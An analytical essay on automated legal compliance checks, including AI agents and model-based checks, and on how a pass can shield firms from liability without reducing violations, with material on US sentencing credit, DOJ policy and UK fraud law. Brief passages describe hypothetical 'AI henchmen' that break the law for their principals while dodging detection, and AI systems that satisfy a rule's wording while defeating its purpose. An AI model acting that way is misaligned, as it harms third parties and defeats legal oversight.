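# When automated legal compliance checks become cover rather than constraint

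## What an automated legal compliance check is and what a pass can change

An automated compliance check is software, sometimes an AI model, that assesses whether an action meets a legal rule and records the result. Banks run such checks on payments, and exporters run them on shipments. A pass is a recorded finding that the action is lawful. A false pass is a pass on an action that breaks the law. The checked party is the person, firm or agency whose actions the software assesses. It is often also the party that bought the software, chose its settings and keeps its records.

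An automated legal compliance check can stop people from breaking the law. It can also leave their plans unchanged and give them a document that makes punishment less likely. Lawyers argued about the same problem with human compliance departments long before AI. But an AI model can read a plan and a statute and return an opinion in minutes, so organizations can now check far more of what they do.

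### Four kinds of check

The oldest kind of automated compliance check applies a fixed rule. A bank's sanctions software compares the names on a payment with a government list of people and companies the bank may not deal with, and holds the payment if a name matches closely enough. Anyone can inspect the rule. The software considers nothing else, so it lets through a payment to a listed person's unlisted business partner.

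Scoring tools estimate likelihoods. A money-laundering monitor might give every account a score from 0 to 100, based on cash deposits and foreign transfers, and send each account above 80 to an analyst. Somebody at the bank has to choose that threshold. If they raise it to 90, fewer accounts reach the analyst, though no customer has done anything differently.

A third kind uses an AI model that reads ordinary language. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) gives an example of how far this departs from a fixed rule. German copyright law lets people copy images for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out in a "machine readable" way. The usual method is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which scraping programs may access it. In a lawsuit against LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large lists of image addresses, the copyright owners had instead written their refusal in plain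 prose in their terms of service. A trial court in Hamburg took the view that this could also count as machine readable, since language models can now find such terms and work out what they forbid.

The same ability lets a model assess a whole proposal. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a suggestion by John Nay and Troy Paredes that regulators host AI systems for "self-service preclearance". A business would describe what it wants to do and learn within minutes whether the plan complies or whether it must provide more information. Companies can do something similar in-house. Ohm mentions reports that Meta would automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

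Finally, developers can build the check into an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer as well as producing text. The same model that would perform an act also judges whether it is legal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, and the February 2025 version included a rule that models must comply with applicable laws. An agent following this rule should refuse if a user tells it to break into a competitor's server. There may be no compliance officer or form, and the only record is whatever log the operator keeps. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, quote the rule and add that it is unclear how well deployed systems follow the law.

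### One action, from facts to file

O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a hypothetical statute that would fine anyone who, without authorization, exports the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of certain dangerous AI models. The statute, whose figures are all placeholders, covers a model if its training used computing power worth more than $10 million at fair market rates and the model would either give a person without advanced training in synthetic biology a 50 percent better chance of engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect only once an automated system could determine which models it covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent each and a price of at most $10,000 per check.

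Suppose a firm wants to send a model's weights to a customer abroad, and its staff enter the facts into the compliance software. Training the model cost the firm $9 million because it gets its chips at a steep discount, but the same computing would have cost anyone else $12 million. If the staff enter $9 million, the software can work correctly and still return a false pass.

Then the software applies the rule. The cost condition is arithmetic, but the pathogen condition requires the software to estimate how much the model would help a novice, compared with a novice who has only the internet. O'Keefe and Frazier note that current methods for this rely heavily on human experts. Whoever builds the software must turn the statute's phrase into a test, and a pass means only that the model met that test.

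The effect of 1 percent error rates depends on how many models the law covers. If the software checks 1,000 models and 20 of them fall under the statute, then at the permitted limit it misses 1 percent of the 20, or one false pass in every five batches of that size. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 980, or about ten. In total it flags roughly 30 models, a third of them by mistake.

Staff will notice that, and it will affect how they use overrides. Somebody at the firm usually has authority to release a flagged model or hold back one that passed. When a third of the flags are wrong, overriding them starts to seem reasonable, even though the flagged models include dangerous ones as well as harmless ones. The imaginary statute provides for a readable summary so that a human can review each result. The value of that review depends on whether the reviewer has the time to read the summary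 and the standing to refuse.

Last, the system stores a record. A full record holds the facts entered, the software version, the finding, and the name and reasons of anyone who overrode it. A thin record holds only the word "passed" and a date, so nobody could later discover from it that $9 million was the wrong number.

### What a pass can do

Some checks control whether an action can go ahead. For example, the firm's systems may block the export of the weights unless the check returns a pass. Many others only produce advice, which the business can follow or ignore.

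A pass also creates evidence. Two years later, a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer will ask for the file to find out what the firm knew at the time. For the firm, a pass is one of the better things they could find there, while a flag that a manager overrode is about the worst.

A pass can also change liability, meaning whether the checked party must answer for what it did and how heavily. A legislature can provide for this directly, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a presumption of compliance for firms that properly use approved tools. More often, a pass affects liability through ordinary legal rules, three of which matter most here.

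To prove negligence, an injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the harm. The defendant can use a pass from a well-regarded tool to argue that it took enough care, but the pass doesn't settle the matter, since a reasonable firm might have seen that the tool was wrong.

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is also liable for torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue) that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort. A pass therefore helps the employer mainly by supporting the employee's defence, for instance by helping to show that the employee acted with reasonable care. Several scholars want to extend the rule to AI agents, so that whoever directs an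 agent is liable for its "torts".

Under corporate criminal liability, a company can be convicted as well as the individuals involved. In American federal courts, a company can be guilty when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if company policy forbade it. A pass may show that nobody had the guilty state of mind the crime requires. If it doesn't, it rarely prevents a conviction, but it can affect prosecutors' decisions about the charge and judges' decisions about the sentence.

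These effects can occur separately. A firm that keeps passes on file but doesn't block actions that fail the check gains the evidence, and perhaps the lighter treatment, without changing its conduct. An agent that refuses an order without logging the refusal changes what happens but leaves no record to show a court.

### The hopeful case

There are serious reasons to want more of these checks. Ohm argues that AI will push the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm reasons that most compliance work is relatively routine legal work, so whatever AI can do for lawyers it can do sooner for compliance staff. Ohm reviews the European Union's AI Act, which critics have called crippling, and finds that AI can at least partly automate every one of its supposedly burdensome requirements, from technical documentation to staff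 training. Small firms would benefit too, because cheap AI-based consultancies would serve them. Ohm also argues that if AI is too unreliable for even routine compliance work, the case for regulating it is stronger.

Ohm's definition of a burden covers the effort of working out what a law requires and documenting that one has done it, but leaves out the changes in behavior the law is meant to bring about. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, the police still have to dismantle their systems and find other ways to investigate, and Ohm does not count that work. So the prediction is that checking and documenting will take almost no effort, while obeying may take as much as ever. This plainly helps a firm that wants to obey but could never afford to find out how, but it also makes the document easier to get for a firm that mainly wants the document.

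O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, share much of Ohm's optimism but expect larger costs to remain. They cite estimates that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion in the United States and Canada, and that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. AI agents could track changes in the law, rewrite internal procedures to match and file the reports, but they could not shorten a compulsory six-month wait or guard a data center. O'Keefe and Frazier also worry that a law written on the assumption of cheap compliance may come into force before compliance is cheap, so their hypothetical statute would not take effect until the software is available. A shorter version of their argument, Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, adds a benefit for regulators, who commonly receive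 inaccurate or outdated data from firms and lack the staff to pursue them.

The most ambitious hope is to build the check into the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out lawful ones by illegal means. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever directs them and willing to break the law when that is advantageous. A competent henchman would, in effect, check its odds of getting caught and avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace, because those get its principal into trouble.

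The case for law-following agents is strongest in government. A human official who receives an unlawful order has reason to fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, but O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, observe that an AI agent has no such fear. Legal immunities already shield the state from many suits. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to cut off a prisoner's medicine as punishment for disrespect, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the statute does not cover it because it is not a "person". The state is immune and the medical staff were deceived, so the prisoner has no one to sue.

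One could punish the agent itself by disabling it or confiscating its assets, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds such sanctions very hard to design. O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead to make AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights, and to require developers to design them to honor those duties. Hernandez Delgado treats this as the proposal's central innovation in a critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025).

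More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to test the idea. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about private firms. Some thought that making companies liable for their AI agents, much as employers are for employees, would give them enough reason to be careful. Others pointed to cybersecurity, where insurers cover firms against lawsuits and this doesn't seem to have improved security practices. Few disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human staff. Participants also raised problems that no liability rule would solve. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and designers must decide whether an agent should interpret a statute by its wording or its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns of systems that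 learn to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments prove an agent follows the law before deploying it in a high-stakes role, and that permission depend on a minimum evaluation score. That evaluation is also a compliance check. An agency whose agent scores well can cite the pass if the agent later does something unlawful. Even the most carefully designed agent therefore raises the same question as the bank's payment software, which is whether a pass changes what the checked party does or only what happens to it afterwards.

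## Telling a check that constrains from one that gives cover

Suppose an exporter without compliance software sends ten unlawful shipments a year. Each has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a $500,000 fine, so the expected fine is $50,000 per shipment. After the exporter installs a compliance check, it sends seven unlawful shipments a year, and the expected fine falls to $20,000 per shipment because prosecutors are more lenient with a firm that has passing results on file.

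Constraint is the software's effect on what the exporter does, which here means three fewer unlawful shipments. Cover is its effect on the expected fine for each unlawful shipment the exporter still sends, which here is $30,000 lower. Measuring constraint requires knowing what the exporter would have shipped without the software, and measuring cover requires knowing what fine it could have expected for the same shipment without the software. In this example, violations fall by 30 percent, while total expected fines fall by 72 percent, from $500,000 to $140,000.

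Cover doesn't require bad intent. Perhaps the exporter's staff entered every fact honestly into well-regarded software, and the false passes came from an outdated list of restricted goods. A prosecutor might decline to charge the firm, and might be right to. The passes still give the firm cover, because it is treated more leniently than it would have been for the same shipment without them.

The same check can both constrain a company and give it cover, and these effects can work against each other. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose misconduct is profitable even after fines. In each period the authorities have a 40 percent chance of discovering the misconduct. When they do, it stops and the company pays a fine that grows with what it has gained. The company can adopt a compliance program that raises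 the chance of discovery to 60 percent, and in return the authorities cut the fine by 40 percent. Earlier discovery constrains the company by cutting the misconduct short. The smaller fine gives it cover and also makes misconduct more profitable, so the company does more of it.

The table shows total expected harm in the model's units. The higher fine would take two thirds of the profit from misconduct, and the lower fine one third. The first three rows come from Admati and colleagues' worked examples. The last row applies their formula to a hollow program, which earns the discount but leaves the chance of discovery at 40 percent.

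| | Harm with higher fine | Harm with lower fine |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| Working program, compulsory, no discount | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| Working program, 40% discount | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Hollow program, 40% discount | 12.0 | 15.1 |

With the higher fine, earlier discovery alone would reduce harm from 7.1 to 5.1, but the discount then raises it to 8.7, which is worse than having no program. With the lower fine, the same program and discount reduce harm somewhat. Admati and colleagues conclude that such discounts can raise or lower harm, but never lower it when the opportunity for misconduct comes only once, because early discovery then has no further misconduct to prevent. They prefer compulsory programs. American power plants, for example, must report key pollutants every hour and face penalties if they have no system for doing so. The model's numbers are invented, though, and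 its company cares only about profit. A company that wanted to obey the law would respond less to the discount.

### Hard cases

The obvious way to judge a check is to count how often it blocks something, but this can mislead in several ways.

A check that never blocks anything may be worthless, or it may work so well that staff have stopped proposing unlawful acts. The same problem arises with human reviewers. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines how judges in Utah handle police requests for search warrants. The judges eventually approved 98 percent of requests and took a median of three minutes over each review. They opened, reviewed and approved one in ten within a minute. The study infers that judges didn't read many of these warrants carefully or in full. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its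 methods. But even if the timings are right, they only show how carefully judges read, and police who expect a careful reading may still hold back their weakest requests.

The best evidence of whether a check constrains people would come from removing it and watching what they do. American merger law provided such a test. Companies must notify the government before certain acquisitions so that regulators can challenge those that would harm competition. In 2001, the main threshold for notification rose from $10 million to $50 million, as the American Economic Association explains. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Nearly all of the increase came from companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. Merger review had therefore been preventing deals that a count of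 refusals would have missed.

Proposals can also disappear because people go around the check. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) reports that American companies structured an abnormal number of deals to fall just below the notification threshold, and that the cluster moved each year when the threshold did. Hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, showed no such cluster. Anyone testing a firm's check in this way should also look for unlawful acts that staff have split up or relabeled to keep them out of the system.

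Suppose the software flags a third of all proposals and managers release every flagged one. The overrides alone don't show whether the check works. The flags may all be false alarms, in which case the managers are right, or staff may fix each problem before the manager releases the proposal, in which case the check works even though the log shows only overrides. An outside lawyer could find out by rereading a sample of released proposals and comparing them with their first drafts. If the flags were correct and nobody changed anything, the check didn't constrain anyone. Whether it gave the firm cover depends on the records. If they show that managers overrode correct warnings, the firm is worse off than if it had never bought the software, but if they show only the final status, the firm can present the same proposals as reviewed and approved.

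An honest but inaccurate check constrains a firm when it correctly blocks something and gives it cover when it wrongly passes something. Testing the check on cases with known answers shows how often it does each. The test should count false passes and false alarms separately, because designers can reduce one by accepting more of the other. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes software for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A firm buying compliance software may prefer the opposite, since false alarms hold up its business immediately and a false pass may never harm it. The firm's record of corrections is therefore revealing too. If it fixes false alarms within a week but leaves false passes for a year, the remaining errors will increasingly favor the firm, even if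 nobody has lied.

A check that blocks only minor violations can produce impressive statistics. For example, it might reject 4,000 claims a year for dinners above the gift limit but pass a $2 million payment to a consultant who is bribing an official. Such a check constrains the firm only slightly, but it may provide a lot of cover because all those rejections make the firm look strict. One way to test for this is to list the serious violations that came to light in other ways, such as through whistleblowers or lawsuits, and look up what the software did with each. This is a better test than weighting each rejection by the money or harm involved. The list will be incomplete, however. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever detected.

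### Laundering, crumple zones and gaps

Cover is easy to confuse with three other ideas about machines and blame. One is agency laundering, which Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) with an example that involves no computer. A university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but fears the anger of its supporters. So the chair gives the decision to a committee of people known to want the subject gone, then tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

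Rubel and colleagues' definition has five conditions, all of which hold here. The chair is morally responsible for the curriculum and gives the committee a causal role in changing it. The chair also presents the committee as neutral, which obscures how far the chair caused the result, so the chair fails to give colleagues an adequate account. A different chair might foresee the same vote but appoint the committee because they sincerely believe in democratic government. That wouldn't be laundering, because that chair would have to account only for appointing the committee.

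Agency laundering means failing to account for what one did, while cover means paying less for it, so each can occur without the other. Houston's school district used proprietary software to rate its teachers, and over three years it dismissed between 20 and 25 percent of those rated ineffective. Teachers could not audit their scores, and the district would not correct mistakes because recalculating one score meant paying to recalculate them all. Rubel and colleagues consider this agency laundering, but it did not protect the district in court, where the judge agreed that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process. By contrast, a firm that published every setting of its compliance software and openly claimed a legal presumption in its favor would not be laundering its agency, but it would still pay less.

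A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation. For example, under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but if the pilot fails, the official conclusion can only be that the pilot was at fault. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

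A compliance check can give the firm cover while leaving an employee to take the blame. For example, the firm may show prosecutors its software while the junior analyst who clicked "approve" loses their job. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, described a similar pattern in pre-AI compliance programs, which companies used to push liability down onto "wayward" employees. It therefore matters whose risk one measures, since the same pass can reduce the firm's risk and increase the analyst's.

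Matthias's responsibility gap also differs from cover. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, so Matthias argues that nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. One example is an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting. Cover reduces the consequences that someone would otherwise have faced for a violation, whether or not they deserve blame.

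A check that only gives advice rarely creates a responsibility gap, because if the software wrongly passes a shipment, a manager still decides to send it. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent both judges an action and carries it out. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that as an agent plans, delegates and revises its actions, it becomes harder to identify who controlled a decision. But people can also claim a responsibility gap that isn't there. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company that sells a learning toy robot without fully testing whether it could injure a toddler. If the company later says nobody could have predicted the injury, it is engaging in agency laundering, because it obscures its own part in what happened.

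### Why checks might drift toward cover

In an early version of the argument that compliance turns into cover, Laufer compared compliance to insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance has slightly less reason to guard against fires, and a company that has bought just enough compliance to shift liability has less reason to be careful. Spending less would leave the company exposed, and it would see spending more as inefficient. Laufer thought the problem more likely because prosecutors and courts cannot objectively judge whether compliance efforts work.

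For automated checks, the argument has five premises:

1. A pass lowers the cost of breaking the law.
2. The courts, prosecutors and regulators who grant this relief cannot easily tell a working check from a hollow one.
3. The checked party, or a seller it pays, chooses and adjusts the check.
4. People can get an AI check to approve a plan without telling it any visible falsehood.
5. People who hold a pass take less care, or others blame them less.

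Therefore, without countermeasures, liability falls by more than violations do.

The conclusion depends on a pass reducing liability for a violation. Some lawyers doubt that it should. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, who thought it "difficult to justify treating someone as essentially immune" because they rely on an AI system. If courts gave no weight to passes, most of the argument would fail. The conclusion also requires a fair number of false passes. Otherwise, the extra liability from flags that managers overrode could outweigh the reduction from passes.

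If passing a check reduces a company's liability, liability can fall by more than violations do, even when the authorities know exactly how well the check works and nobody tampers with it. Both conditions hold for the working program in Admati and colleagues' model. Fines in the model are proportional to harm, so a 40 percent discount cuts the fine per unit of harm by 40 percent. With the higher fine, the company does 22 percent more harm, but its expected fines fall by 27 percent. With the lower fine, harm falls by 17 percent and expected fines fall by about half.

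How much damage the relief does depends partly on whether authorities can recognize a hollow check. With the lower fine, harm falls from 13.1 to 10.9 when the discount goes to a working program, but rises to 15.1 when it goes to a hollow one. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies lack the information to tell the difference, so giving credit for compliance encourages cosmetic compliance, programs that reduce liability without reducing violations. Authorities who could tell the difference could refuse the discount to hollow programs, and shrink it for working ones if it was too generous.

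Checks are likely to get worse over time when the firm being checked controls the software. An independent agency's software would also make mistakes, but the agency would have no particular reason to keep the ones that help the firm. A firm that can change the threshold or switch sellers does have a reason to keep them, and so does a seller who wants to keep the contract, much like an auditor paid by the company it audits.

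The other two premises strengthen the argument, but it doesn't need them. Companies could get cover from human compliance departments long before anyone could reword a question until an AI model approved the plan. Rewording makes false passes easier to get and harder to detect. If people with passes also become careless, violations will rise. If the public blames them less, they will escape some of the disgrace as well as some of the fines.

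## How sentencing and charging rules reward compliance programs

Suppose a violation would earn a company $3 million, and the company has a 20 percent chance of getting caught and paying a $20 million penalty. The expected penalty is $4 million, so a company that cares only about money will obey the law. If having a compliance program would cut the penalty by 40 percent, the expected penalty falls to $2.4 million and breaking the law becomes profitable, as it would with any discount above 25 percent.

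An effective program would raise the chance of getting caught as well as lower the penalty. If it raised that chance from 20 to 25 percent, the expected penalty would be $3 million even after the 40 percent discount, and the company could expect no profit from the violation. If the program left the chance at 20 percent, the company could expect to gain $600,000, minus the cost of the program.

American companies can get credit for a compliance program from prosecutors deciding whether to charge them, or from a judge at sentencing. The credit is for the program as a whole. A pass from an automated check doesn't earn credit by itself, but it is evidence that the company had a program and used it.

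### How judges calculate a fine

Federal judges calculate a company's fine using a formula from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which first issued guidelines for organizations in 1991. Eastman (2010), in *Revising the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines to Eliminate the Focus on Compliance Programs*, explains that judges must calculate the recommended range but, since a 2005 Supreme Court ruling, need not follow it.

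The formula in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the offense, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a table figure that rises with the seriousness of the offense. A company that made $10 million from a fraud therefore has a base fine of at least $10 million. The Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) raises the table's figures for inflation. For offenses committed on or after November 1, 2026, a $10 million base fine corresponds to offense level 27 instead of 28.

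The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points. Involvement by people in authority can add up to five points, with more for larger companies. Obstructing justice adds three, and recent similar misconduct and violating a court order can each add up to two. An effective compliance program subtracts three points. Reporting the offense, cooperating and accepting responsibility can together subtract up to five.

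Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the judge multiplies the base fine by both to get the fine range. The multipliers run from 0.05 and 0.20 for a score of zero or less to 2 and 4 for a score of ten or more.

For example, two companies might each have a base fine of $10 million. Company A has 300 employees and goes to trial. One of its sales managers joined in the fraud, which adds two points, and a court convicted the company of a similar fraud eight years earlier, which adds one. Company B has no aggravating facts, and it loses two points by cooperating and accepting responsibility.

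| | Culpability score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, no program credit | 8 | $16–32 million |
| Company A, program credit | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Company B, no program credit | 3 | $6–12 million |
| Company B, program credit | 0 | $0.5–2 million |

The credit saves Company A 37.5 percent, close to the discount in the opening example. It saves Company B more than 80 percent, because the multipliers fall steeply at the bottom of the scale.

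The judge also adds any gain that the company has not already given up, for instance by repaying victims. A fine based on the gain still deters poorly when few violations are discovered. The highest multiplier is 4, so the most such a company can pay, including the return of the gain, is five times what it made. If it has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, it can expect to break even. At those odds, a violation with a lower culpability score is profitable even without credit for a compliance program. Credit changes the company's decision only if the full penalty would otherwise deter it, perhaps because the victims lost far more than the company gained or because lawsuits would follow.

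### What earns the credit and what forfeits it

Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines lists the minimum requirements for an effective program. The company must have standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime. Its board must understand and oversee the program, and someone senior must take overall responsibility. The people who run it day to day need adequate resources and direct access to the board. The company must also make reasonable efforts to keep known wrongdoers out of positions of authority, train its staff, monitor for crimes, evaluate the program periodically and give employees a safe way to report suspicions. It must enforce the program through incentives and discipline, and after a crime it must respond and try to prevent another. It must also reassess its risks periodically, as the basis for all these measures.

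An automated check can do part of the preventing and monitoring, but it can't oversee itself or discipline anyone. Under the guidelines, failing to prevent the offense being sentenced does not necessarily make a program ineffective, so a company may still get credit when its check wrongly approved the conduct. Failing to follow industry practice also counts against a program. Once most firms in an industry run automated checks, a firm without one may find credit harder to get, even if the checks achieve little.

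A company loses the credit if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it. It also normally loses the credit if a senior executive, or someone responsible for the compliance program, took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. The same applies to the leaders of a unit with 200 or more employees where the offense happened.

When the culprit is a manager below that level who has substantial authority, like Company A's sales manager, the judge presumes the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies when a senior person is involved at a company with fewer than 200 employees. Company A's earlier conviction would make it harder to prove its program was effective, since repeated misconduct casts doubt on whether a program works.

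A company can avoid both the bar and the presumption if it meets four conditions. The people who run its compliance program must report directly to the board and must not have been involved in the offense. The program must have detected the offense before outsiders did or were reasonably likely to, and the company must have reported the offense promptly.

Willful ignorance here means failing to investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. Passing an automated compliance check could help an executive argue against such a finding, because a pass suggests there was nothing to investigate.

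### Eleven reductions in thirty years

Judges hardly ever grant the credit for an effective compliance program. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a review of Sentencing Commission data, covers 4,946 organizations sentenced from fiscal year 1992 through 2021. Only 11 of them received the credit, and 89.6 percent had no program of any kind.

The credit is rare partly because the fine formula often doesn't apply. It excludes environmental crimes, for example, which are among the most common offenses by organizations. But even among the 2,421 organizations for which judges used the formula, the 11 that received the credit make up only about 0.5 percent. A lack of programs doesn't fully explain this either, since 398 organizations had some sort of program before sentencing. In fiscal year 2021, more than half of the sentenced organizations had one, and the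 credit was still very rare.

Seven of the 11 companies also received extra points because people in authority had taken part in the offense or tolerated it. None of the 11 had reported the offense to the authorities, and six had fewer than 50 employees. The court records that Grilli and colleagues used don't describe the programs in enough detail to show what persuaded the judges.

Courts still rarely give organizations credit for effective compliance programs. In fiscal year 2025, they sentenced 110 organizations, applied the fine formula to 36 of them, and gave one credit for an effective program, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

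These figures show that a company can't count on a discount from the judge. They don't rule out that programs reduce punishment, because the Commission counts only convicted organizations. Many cases end earlier, in agreements on which the Commission collects no data. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors promise not to charge a company that meets certain conditions. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but suspend it.

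A compliance program can be very valuable to a company even if most sentenced companies don't have one. Suppose 100 companies commit similar crimes, and half of them have programs. Prosecutors reach agreements with 45 of the 50 that have programs but with only 10 of the 50 that don't. Courts then sentence the other 45 companies, and 89 percent of those have no program, almost exactly the share in the real data.

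The same share could arise in other ways. Good programs may prevent most crimes, so companies with programs rarely end up in court. Or the share may reflect company size, since 70 percent of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and very small firms seldom have formal programs. Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective program may contribute to a company's prosecution. That is plausible, but sentencing data can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require comparing companies that prosecutors charged with similar ones they didn't charge, and prosecutors seldom explain why they decided not to charge a company.

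### Credit before any charge

Prosecutors have been instructed to consider compliance programs since 1999, when Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, included a program's existence and adequacy among eight factors to weigh before charging a company. A second memo, in 2003, warned prosecutors about "paper programs". A program does not absolve a company, but as Grilli and colleagues note, it may lead the Justice Department to defer prosecution or use other means to change how the company does business. Avoiding a conviction can be worth more to a company than a smaller fine, because a conviction can drive away customers.

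The department's Criminal Division judges programs using *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which dates from 2017. Prosecutors ask whether a program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. They draw the details from section 8B2.1, which judges also use, so the guidelines have shaped far more cases than the 11 in which a judge granted the reduction.

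The division added questions about AI in September 2024. Nicole Argentieri, who then led it, said prosecutors would consider whether a company was vulnerable to criminal schemes involving "false approvals and documentation generated by AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. Prosecutors also examine how companies manage the risks of AI inside their compliance programs, according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. For example, they ask whether the company tests its AI to make sure it works as intended, and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess the results.

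In March 2026, *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) still based its advice to companies on the 2024 text. *DOJ Antitrust Division Issues Updated Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs* (Kowalczyk, Lindsay and Stilson, 2024) reports that the Antitrust Division has its own guidance, which closely follows the Criminal Division's.

A company that had tested its automated check on known violations could answer these questions easily, but one whose records held only the word "passed" and a date would struggle. Prosecutors can therefore use the questions to deny credit for an ineffective check. It is much less clear how often they press for answers, since most of their conversations with companies are private.

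The largest rewards now go to companies that turn themselves in. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice released its first department-wide enforcement policy for corporate criminal cases. It covers all such cases except antitrust, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

Under the Justice Department's self-disclosure policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully, and promptly puts things right. The company pays no penalty and avoids an outside monitor, as Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* explains, but it must still give up what it gained from the misconduct. Prosecutors can withhold this treatment if the misconduct was egregious or pervasive, or if the company is a repeat offender.

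A company may fall just short, for instance because it cooperated and put things right but reported too late for the disclosure to count as voluntary. Unless the case is particularly egregious, it still gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, no monitor, and 50 to 75 percent off the penalty, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. That reduction is well above the 25 percent that would make the violation in the opening example worthwhile.

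For this credit, a compliance program matters more after the crime than at the time of it, because remediation includes building or repairing one. None of the credit depends mainly on having had a program when the crime occurred, let alone one that passed a compliance check. If a company doesn't qualify under the policy, prosecutors keep their discretion over the form of the resolution and the size of the penalty, and the quality of the existing program can still matter a lot in those decisions.

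### A complete defense in Britain

British law goes further, because a compliance program can lead to an acquittal. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization is criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. Prosecutors do not have to show that its managers knew. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The offense came into force on September 1, 2025, and carries an unlimited fine.

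In the opening example, a 25 percent chance of a successful defense would reduce the expected penalty from $4 million to $3 million, the same as a guaranteed 25 percent discount. The defense can therefore provide as much cover as a discount, even if most companies that try it lose.

But the Act also makes companies liable for frauds they could previously have disowned, so it may increase the expected penalty overall. And if a senior manager commits the fraud while acting within their authority, the company can be guilty of the fraud itself, and reasonable procedures are no defense to that charge.

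The government's guidance describes what procedures should cover, including risk assessment, training and monitoring, but following it does not guarantee an acquittal. The Bribery Act 2010 offers a similar defense to firms with "adequate procedures". In 2018 a jury rejected it and convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, even though the firm had general policies against dishonesty and had itself reported the bribery.

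### Too much credit or too little

Laufer's paradox of compliance is that rewarding companies for compliance programs may lead some of them to break the law more. The company in the opening example would have obeyed the law without the prospect of credit. With that prospect, the violation is worthwhile as long as a hollow program costs less than $600,000, and the same program can cover ten such violations if the opportunities come up. The paradox therefore gets worse if compliance becomes as cheap as Ohm expects.

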